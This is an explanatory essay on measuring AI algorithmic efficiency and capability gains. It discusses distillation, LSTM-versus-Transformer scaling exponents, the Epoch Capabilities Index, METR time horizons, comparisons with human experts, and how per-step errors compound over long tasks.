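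The measured saving from better data depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents, legal opinions and medical papers, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the test questions resemble ordinary web prose. On a coding test, the Pile could have done better.

The relative contributions of data and model design may also differ in large training runs. Small models benefit a lot from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity. A large model can train on lower-quality text without much harm, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. Many changes in model design mainly keep large runs from becoming unstable or too slow, so their benefit doesn't show up as a saving in a small experiment. The 12-to-3.7 split is good evidence about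 small models, but it may not apply to the largest ones.

### Distillation and catching up

The compute needed to reach a known level of ability can fall much faster than the best achievable level rises. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is the clearest reason. If a rival uses it to match the world's best model with a tenth of the compute, that counts as a tenfold gain in efficiency under the cheapest-model method. As with DistilBERT, that saving doesn't help anyone build a model better than the original.

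Scher's figures describe this kind of catching up. They help predict how soon other developers will be able to afford a given level of ability, but they probably overstate how much a leading company gains. Ho and colleagues were more interested in the leaders, so they left out models known to come from distillation. This made little difference to their estimate, which was six times a year without those models and about five with them.

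That could mean distillation explains less of the progress than people suppose, or that the labels are unreliable, because companies rarely disclose how they made their training data. Ho and colleagues think even OpenAI's o3, a leading model in its day, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concludes that data and distillation together explain a lot of the progress, but isn't convinced they explain all of it, since studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

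None of the estimates measures the effect of post-training well either, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. In one comparison on Epoch AI's list, Ho and Berg (2025) found that early reasoning models did as well on science and maths tests as older methods would have with about ten times the training compute. Part of that gain requires extra compute outside training, because reasoning models produce much more text for each answer, which makes them more expensive to run.

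### Savings that depend on the size of the run

Another explanation for the fast measured progress is that some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Most estimates assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. On a chart of loss against compute with logarithmic axes, its line would then be parallel to the old method's. If the new line is steeper, the proportion saved grows with the budget.

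In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by training small models of old and new designs. They mainly compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before it. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly.

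The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 11 million. The training runs used from about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTM runs staying below 10^17. Even the largest run used about one ten-millionth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek V4 Pro.

At around 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach the same loss. At around 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times as much.

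The gap grows because the two designs have different scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues found that the reducible loss, which is the loss above a floor of 1.9, falls as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times the compute to get the same 19% reduction. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

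### Where a 20,000-fold gain comes from

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their estimate of a typical large training run in 2025. At that size, they estimate that modern methods are 21,400 times as efficient as an LSTM. The total breaks down as follows:

- The switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributes a factor of 846.
- The switch from the 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and data to the 2022 Chinchilla advice contributes nearly 10.
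- Everything else they counted contributes about 2.5.

These factors multiply, so it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes account for 91% of the total.

The second change required no invention, only a correction to advice from 2020. That advice led developers to build models that were too large and train them on too little text, which wasted a larger share of compute as budgets grew. According to the formula in the paper, the correction saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP but cuts the compute needed about sevenfold at 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this from the original Chinchilla constants and did not train models to check it. With the corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, the same calculation at 2 × 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of about fivefold instead of nearly tenfold.

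Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 6,930 times from 2012 to 2023, the period the threefold estimate covers. That is 2.23 times a year. The 2024 paper put the total gain at 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could account for the difference.

### Gains that overlap, grow or shrink

The smaller innovations saved less compute together than their separate savings predicted. Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Moving a step called normalisation back to its older, later position in each layer increased the compute needed by 87%. An older way of encoding each token's position increased it by 44%, and an older activation function (the simple calculation that each unit applies to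 its inputs) increased it by 17%. Multiplying all the separate effects predicted that the fully older version would need 3.43 times the compute. When the team put all the old components back at once, it needed only 1.33 times as much.

They explain that parts designed for each other work best together. An engine from a Ford Model T would perform worse in a modern car than it did in the original, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. They also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do. A company that calculates a tenfold saving by multiplying the results of many separate tests has probably overstated it.

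Other methods may become more valuable in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with a fixed twofold gain based on earlier papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to two papers that found larger gains, about 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and about 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Both found that the gain keeps growing with compute, though they disagree about its size. Data filtering may become less valuable in larger runs. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering helps at small compute budgets but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

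A tenfold saving should therefore be stated with the compute budget at which it was measured. If a method saves tenfold at 10^21 FLOP and the saving doubles with each tenfold increase in budget, it will save 160-fold at 10^25 FLOP. If the saving halves each time instead, the new method will need more compute than the old one at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The most convincing evidence is a series of runs at increasing budgets that comes close to the size the developer plans to use. Magic's runs, which reached about 10^24 FLOP, come much closer to this than most academic experiments.

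### Efficiency growth that is really compute growth

If a method saves proportionally more compute in larger runs, its measured efficiency rises whenever developers spend more on compute, even if nobody discovers anything new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that have the same design but are trained with increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

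Most of the efficiency gain in the paper's results depends on training runs getting larger. Forethought used the paper's figures to estimate how much. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the original switch to Transformers.

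*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme formula to show how compute could limit the benefit of better methods. The usual assumption is that an index of AI capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. The paper replaces this with:

capability index = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms now help only until A reaches T. With 10 units of compute, raising A from 1 to 10 raises the index from 10 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 leaves it at 100. A developer with 1,000 units of compute would get the full benefit of the same algorithms.

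Real methods are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but even with a milder version of the effect, a method that gives a leading company a tenfold saving may save a university laboratory much less compute. The effect also makes past rates of progress a poor guide to a future in which compute stops growing, which matters for forecasts of self-accelerating AI research.

### How far to trust the small experiments

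*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the finding that progress has favoured large runs as conclusive. Epoch AI is more cautious, mainly because Gundlach and colleagues extended their results across more than five powers of ten, a range over which a small error in the slope becomes a large one in the result. Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate is a 3,360-fold total gain at 2023 budgets. When they tested its sensitivity by changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two big changes still accounted for most of it.

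The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but hardly any time on LSTMs. When the team turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's scaling curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, which is more than the whole gap between the two designs in the smallest runs. The main comparison includes this fix, but other settings could still improve larger LSTMs.

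Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also have a steeper curve than LSTMs when they model speech. But other earlier studies found that most changes in design and optimiser leave the slope almost the same, as Gundlach and colleagues found for everything they tested except the LSTM. These results suggest that changes of slope are real but rare. The Transformer's advantage seems likely to grow with compute, but any particular figure for it at 10^23 FLOP is very uncertain.

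The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment partly tests whether scale-dependent gains explain much of the measured progress. If they do, efficiency should have improved more slowly in this experiment, because its largest runs are small and its oldest and newest recipes are both Transformers, which excludes the switch from LSTMs. Efficiency did improve more slowly, by a factor of 1.57 a year instead of three. But the researchers mention several other possible reasons for the low figure, including their choice of recipes and tests, and they did not train models large enough to see whether the gains grow with scale.

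Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or post-training, which may be where most recent progress has come from. They relied on earlier studies to estimate the effect of data, because comparing losses on different texts isn't very meaningful. In one of these studies, a filtered collection called DCLM was ten times as efficient as the weakest alternatives, while most common web collections were within a factor of three of each other. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than methods whose gains depend on scale.

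Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, because it works badly on models that rarely succeed at a task, and small models seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. The effect would be hard to measure because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, each of which can change the result. Much of the value of reinforcement learning may also come from helping models with unfamiliar tasks, for which researchers have no agreed measure.

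## What "ten times more capable" could mean

A tenfold efficiency gain means exactly that the new method needs a tenth of the operations. "Ten times more capable" would be equally exact if capability had a scale on which it made sense to multiply scores. Some of the scales researchers use don't allow this, and the others measure something narrower than capability.

### Why a multiple needs a true zero

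The ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. 20 is twice 10 in degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, where the warmer one is 36% higher, and 293 and 283 in kelvins, where it is less than 4% higher. Celsius and Fahrenheit start at arbitrary points. Of the three scales, only Kelvin starts at absolute zero, so only its ratios describe how much hotter one thing is than another. Equal differences stay equal on all three scales, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30 whichever scale is used.

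Statisticians call Celsius an interval scale, which has equal steps but no true zero. A ratio scale, such as length or money, has equal steps and a true zero. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only the order.

A test score of zero doesn't mean zero ability, so test scores aren't a ratio scale for ability, even though they can't go below zero. Suppose one model answers 10 of 50 maths questions correctly and another answers 40, four times as many. If the examiner adds 50 easy questions that both models get right, the scores become 60 and 90. The better model's score is now only 1.5 times as high, although neither model has changed.

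Even when a measure has a true zero, the multiple depends on what one counts. When a model's success rate on a task rises from 90% to 99%, it succeeds 1.1 times as often and fails a tenth as often, so it could be called either 10% better or ten times better. Its odds of success rise elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1.

### The case against any general scale

Someone who types twice as fast as a colleague isn't twice as good a writer. Words per minute is a ratio scale, so "twice as fast" is meaningful, and typing has something to do with writing, but the multiple doesn't carry over. AI tests have this problem at two steps, because a score is an imperfect measure of the skill the test is meant to capture, and that skill is an imperfect measure of the ability people care about.

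Test scores are only loosely linked to capability, but they are good enough for ranking models. If one model beats another on many varied tests, it is very probably more capable. The same results can't show how much more capable it is, because stretching the top of the capability scale and squeezing the bottom would not change any ranking. Progress that is steady on one version of the scale would accelerate rapidly on another and slow down on a third, so claims that AI progress is speeding up also depend on the choice of scale.

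The history of temperature offers some hope that AI capability could be measured on a common scale. Early thermometers disagreed with each other, and physicists eventually worked out a theory of heat that gave everyone the same scale. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence yet, but rough comparisons still mean something. Practically anyone who used the models would agree that GPT-4 improved on GPT-2 by much more than GPT-4 Turbo improved on GPT-4, though they would have no good way to agree on a number.

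### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to measure capability on a single scale. It combines many tests, or benchmarks, of different difficulty because no single one suits all models. GPT-2 would score zero on research-level maths problems, while a current model would get nearly everything right on the tests of 2019.

It borrows its approach from item response theory, a set of methods for marking exams when different people answer different questions. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

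score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. With s set to 1, the model scores 73% when C is one unit above D, 88% at two units, and 95% at three.

A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

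The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change how well it fits the scores. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the size of the unit. In the original paper, zero was the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

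Ratios between models' scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 scored 66% higher than GPT-4 in the original units (2.65 and 1.60), but 19% higher on the published index (about 150 and 126). Differences stay much more consistent when the units change, so it makes sense to add points or compare one gap with another.

Even the equal steps depend on assuming an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. A different curve would space the models differently. Ho and colleagues also note that one number can't describe everything a model does. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than it predicted on one that involved images. The index leaves out speed and price, and leans towards maths and reasoning because many of the available benchmarks do.

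### What ten times the compute adds to the index

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the ECI rises logarithmically with training compute, by about 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase (one natural-log unit). A tenfold increase is 2.3 of these units, so it adds about 15 points.

The estimate is probably too high for compute alone. It comes from a line fitted across many models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so gains from better methods are counted as gains from compute. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

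Comparing models built with the same recipe avoids most of this problem. Ho and colleagues' average slope for three families of Llama models converts to about 9 ECI points for ten times the compute. The individual families range from 7 to 11 points.

Epoch AI's September 2026 scores show how rough such slopes are. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scores 15 points higher than the 7-billion one, for about ten times the compute, but the 34-billion model scores a point lower than the 13-billion one. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 10 points, and going from 70 to 405 billion adds only 3.5. Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the largest used much more compute but no more data. The 8-billion model's score is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 104 to 121.

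The best available estimate is therefore that ten times the compute adds about 7 to 15 points, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart, so even 15 points is less than two-thirds of that gap. The estimate applies to a tenfold efficiency gain only if the gain affects benchmark scores the same way extra compute does.

Since September 2024 the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, ten times the compute is equivalent to between six months and just over a year of progress at the frontier.

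The yearly rate also gives a rough check on the slope. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves threefold to tenfold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold to 45-fold. A gain of 14 points a year is then equivalent to 8 to 12 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. These growth rates are uncertain, especially for the past two years, but the result largely overlaps with the 7 to 11 points from the Llama models and is below the 15 points from the line across all models.

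Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all of them concentrated in programming and maths, where a computer can easily check answers. The fourth, a set of machine learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. An index built from other kinds of work might show a slower yearly rate of progress and a different return to compute.

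### Turning points into multiples

Converting ECI points into a scale that allows multiplication is easy, but the result depends on the conversion chosen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines capability as e^ECI, which is convenient for a growth model. Each extra point then multiplies capability by 2.72. On this scale, ten times the compute multiplies capability by about three million.

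A three-million-fold gain under this definition does not mean that AI becomes three million times smarter. The paper puts Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7, which would make it 2.7 times as capable. The paper notes that the size of the number depends on how it defines capability, and that its result about self-accelerating research would be the same under a different definition.

The odds of success on a particular benchmark give a more natural multiple. Fifteen ECI points equal about 0.63 of the original units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that gain raises a score from 50% to 65% and multiplies the odds of success by 1.9. On a benchmark four times as steep, it raises the score from 50% to 93% and multiplies the odds by 12. So the same gain in general capability could make a model "twice as good" at one test and "twelve times as good" at another.

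### The length of task a model can complete

METR measures AI capability using time, which has a true zero. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may take much more or less time.

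GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, GPT-4's was five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR covered this range by combining three sets of tasks, from single steps in software work that take 1 to 30 seconds to research engineering problems designed to occupy an expert for eight hours.

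To find how the horizon depends on compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They found a power law:

time horizon = constant × (training compute)^0.454

The exponent is the elasticity, so 1% more compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. Ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. A model that could handle one-hour tasks could then handle tasks of nearly three hours. Making the horizon ten times as long would take about 160 times the compute.

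The evidence for the exponent is thin. It comes from 30 data points, and for most of them the team estimated the horizon from other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. The returns also seemed to level off for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained its bigger models on no more text than its smaller ones, and the fit improved when the team adjusted for this. But a formula with falling returns fitted the adjusted data slightly better still, which would mean less than a 2.8-fold gain at the largest budgets.

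Another estimate uses Ho and colleagues' finding that their capability score predicts the logarithm of a model's time horizon fairly well. Each extra unit on their original scale multiplies the horizon by about 40. Combined with their slope for the Llama families, this implies that ten times the compute makes the horizon about 4.2 times as long, with a range from 2.8 to 5.5.

With the steeper slope of 15 ECI points, ten times the compute makes the horizon ten times as long, which is the closest any of these measurements comes to the strong form of the claim. The historical record also seems to support it, because OpenAI's total research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. But both comparisons leave out the improvement in methods over the same period. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year, so effective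 compute grew much faster than the horizon did. The multiples of 2.8 and 4.2 are therefore better guides to what a tenfold gain would do by itself.

### Why a tenfold horizon isn't tenfold ability

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of 50 minutes, ten times GPT-4's five minutes. The two models are 16 points apart on the ECI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly the better model, especially at programming, but calling it ten times as capable would be odd.

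If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the 45-minute gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be nine times as large as the improvement from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4, which could pass professional exams. On a logarithmic scale, the earlier improvement is larger, because the horizon grew 150-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and only tenfold from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before looking for trends, which makes progress look much steadier.

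An expert may answer an easy question in their field in seconds and spend weeks on a hard one. If the time needed rises that steeply with difficulty, a modest improvement in skill can bring much longer tasks within reach, which makes a logarithm a reasonable choice. The plain horizon is arguably a better measure of economic usefulness, because employers pay for time, but only if the tasks are like the ones people get paid for.

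The tasks are tidier than most jobs. According to Second Thoughts, METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks from 0 to 16, and the average was 3.2. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Few if any of the tasks seem to involve negotiating with people or finding out what a client wants. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that a model with an infinite time horizon would not be arbitrarily capable. It could complete any task that people can, however long, but it might still be unable to do things that people can't.

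### Comparison with people

Capability could also be measured by where a model would rank in a human profession. Ryan Greenblatt's June 2025 Redwood Research essay on effective compute does this for AI that already matches top experts. He expects a gain in ability as well as more copies and higher speed.

In the simpler version, a model's rank improves 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th. If the model is already the best, Greenblatt suggests imagining many copies of the Earth and picking the best engineer from all of them. He prefers the other version, in which the model improves by about 1.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is. In a profession of two million people with normally distributed ability, someone one standard deviation above average ranks about 300,000th. Someone three above ranks 2,700th, and someone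 four above ranks 63rd.

These versions can give quite different results. An engineer ranked 2,700th would rise to 135th with a 20-fold improvement in rank, but to about 27th with a gain of 1.2 standard deviations. The difference grows at higher ranks because exceptional people are increasingly rare in a normal distribution. Greenblatt thinks the rank version may describe progress better near the top of the human range, but that it predicts progress that is too slow beyond that range. For example, he expects the best AI we could build for the board game Go to beat the best player from a billion Earths.

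His figure comes mainly from exams. He converted the published percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into standard deviations and took the difference.

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| SAT (US college admission), reading and maths | 0.5 |
| GRE (US graduate admission), quantitative | 1.0 |
| LSAT (US law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus (US advanced school maths) | 1.9 |

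The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so each tenfold increase gave a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations. The gains were similar for OpenAI's reasoning models. On competitive programming and a US maths competition, o1 beat o1-preview by about one standard deviation, and o3 beat o1 by about the same. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, but Greenblatt guessed the ratio between o1-preview and o1.

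He also tried two less direct comparisons, and both gave larger numbers. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Extending that to a brain ten times as large gives about 6 standard deviations. The figure falls to 3 if ten times the compute only makes a model about three times as large, with the rest used for more data. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, went from the level of roughly the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best with less than three times the training time. That suggests about 4 standard deviations for a tenfold increase.

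Neither comparison deserves much weight. A tenfold change is about 20 standard deviations of human brain size, far outside the data, and brain size may correlate with age or with genes that affect intelligence in other ways. The AlphaGo Zero figure compares two moments in one training run, which Greenblatt notes can make progress look misleadingly fast. He still raised his estimate somewhat because of the brain comparison.

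The exam results have problems too. An exam's standard deviation describes the people who sat it, who differ from the members of a profession. GPT-4 also scored close to the maximum on the verbal test. An AI's strengths are distributed differently from a person's. Someone who does very well on the law school test is probably good at many related things, since the test was designed to identify such people, but a model with the same score may lack abilities that every human candidate has. Greenblatt calls the essay more speculative than his usual work.

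Neither version means that AI becomes ten times as capable. A scale of standard deviations has no true zero, so it can't show that one system is ten times as capable as another. Ranks can be divided, but the result doesn't measure the gap in performance, since the runner who finishes 20th in a marathon may be only a few minutes slower than the winner. In the estimate, only the number of copies (three times as many) and their speed (1.25 times as fast) are true multiples. Together they allow 3.75 times as much work, before counting any improvement in its quality.

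### Economic value

Economic value might seem the best scale for measuring capability, because money has a true zero and covers every kind of work. If a model produced ten times as much value as its predecessor, people could reasonably call it ten times as useful.

But there isn't yet enough evidence to calculate how much value ten times the compute would add. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found little direct evidence on how total economic output responds to AI capability. In one survey it cites, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

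Sales figures leave out much of the benefit to users. Another study cited in the paper asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that users gain substantially more than the companies earn. Repeating the study for models trained with different amounts of compute would give the return on compute in dollars, though the result would depend on each model's price and how many people had learned to use it.

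There is slightly more evidence for research work. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers reported getting about four times as much done with Claude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this with a rise of 16 ECI points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. On those figures, ten times the compute would raise an engineer's output less than fourfold, even with the steepest slope. The fourfold figure comes from people whose work suits AI unusually well, and the paper describes it as very likely an overestimate.

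### The same gain on different scales

The table collects the estimates for ten times the effective compute, including the fall in loss from the scaling laws.

| Scale | Effect of ten times the effective compute | What can be multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text | 3% to 11% lower | Prediction error |
| ECI | 7 to 15 points higher | Nothing |
| Capability defined as e^ECI | About 3 million times higher, at 6.5 points per natural-log unit | An index whose size depends on the definition |
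| Time horizon | About 3 to 4 times as long, or 10 times with the steepest slope | Length of task |
| Ability within a profession | About 1.2 standard deviations higher | Nothing |
| Rank within a profession | About 20 times better | Position in the ranking |
| Economic value | No reliable estimate | Money |

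## How lower prediction error turns into ability at tasks

Ten times the effective compute lowers prediction error by only 3% to 11%, yet it seems to let a model complete tasks about three or four times as long. This is partly because long tasks magnify small differences in reliability, which is the usual explanation. Another reason is reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the recent progress but is hardly reflected in prediction error.

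### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes many steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with the same probability p. Its chance of getting through t steps is then p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how long a task can be if the model is to finish it with probability s:

length = ln(s) / ln(p)

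A model that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. The rise from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test made of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Tasks must be much shorter for better than even odds. With 99% accuracy per step, the model has an 80% chance of finishing 22 steps and a 90% chance of finishing 10.

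When p, the accuracy per step, is close to 1, the task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain why progress can look slow and fast at once. METR had found that the time horizons of leading models were doubling about every seven months. By this formula, a model could double its task length by going from 99% accuracy per step to 99.5%, and double it again by going to 99.75%. Each gain in accuracy is half the size of the previous one, so progress would seem to be running out on a benchmark of short questions.

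If a model makes a tenth as many mistakes per step, it can complete tasks ten times as long. This is about as close as anyone has come to an argument for the strong form of the claim. But a tenfold efficiency gain doesn't cut mistakes tenfold. In the Chinchilla fits, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. If mistakes per step fell by the same proportion, the model could complete tasks only 1.4 times as long (1 / 0.7). The 2.8-fold increase in task length that Whitfill and colleagues measured would require mistakes per step to fall by 64%.

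The rate of mistakes that ruin tasks may fall faster than average loss. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't affect whether a task succeeds. An unexpectedly worded comment does no harm to a program, but one wrong variable name can break it. Alternatively, the assumptions behind the formula may be wrong.

### A test of long addition

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The team calls failure at this task a failure of execution, as opposed to reasoning, because the model only has to carry out a simple instruction repeatedly.

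The team tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, that would mean about 95% accuracy per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

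Larger models lasted for many more turns, even though the smaller ones were already close to perfect on a single turn. The benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew, but the team chose not to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes. The result supports the idea that scale improves a kind of reliability that short tests can't detect. The experiment varied model size and did not measure loss, so it doesn't show how much reliability improves for a given drop in loss.

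### Mistakes that cause more mistakes, and mistakes that models fix

The formula treats each step as independent of the ones before it. In the addition task, accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether the cause was the growing length of the text or the model's own errors in it. They rewrote each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

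Both explanations were correct. Even with a flawless history, the models in the main experiment were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the team inserted more wrong answers, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. A model learns in pretraining to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

Increasing scale fixed only one of these problems. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were correct, but they still got worse when the history contained mistakes. Reasoning training fixed the other problem. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success over plausible continuation.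 It may also be because the test removed these models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, leaving less to imitate. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too, while asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

Unlike self-conditioning, which makes feasible tasks shorter than the formula predicts, the ability to repair mistakes makes them longer. If a model errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its feasible task length rises from 69 steps to 693. Software work offers many chances to catch and fix mistakes because failed tests reveal them. Sinha and colleagues count any mistake as final, which suits tasks where errors are hard to undo, such as sending payments.

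Average accuracy can also mislead, because two models with the same average can have very different horizons. A model that never errs on half of all tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half has an average accuracy of 99% per step. It completes at least half of all tasks at any length, so its horizon is unlimited, while a model with 99% accuracy per step on every task has a horizon of 69 steps. Differences between real models are less extreme but can still be large.

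Compounding errors are therefore a reason to expect small improvements to matter a lot on long tasks, but the formula doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much. Sinha and colleagues present it as an illustration, and note that better performance on their addition task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which models shop on a simulated website.

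### OpenAI's case for loss

A November 2026 OpenAI post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ties abilities directly to loss. OpenAI measures each pretrained model's log-perplexity on internal code held out of training. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results.

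Log-perplexity fell by only 8% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by 16% from GPT-4 to the mathematics model that solved open problems, though the differences in ability were large. A tenfold efficiency gain would have roughly the same effect as ten times the compute. That would lower GPT-4's log-perplexity from 0.91 to about 0.78, using the exponent of 0.067 that Ferbach and colleagues fitted to OpenAI's older chart for GPT-4, or to about 0.81, using the 0.050 of the 2020 law. Either result would be between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of the drop from GPT-4 to the mathematics model, if those exponents still hold and the floor is far below these values.

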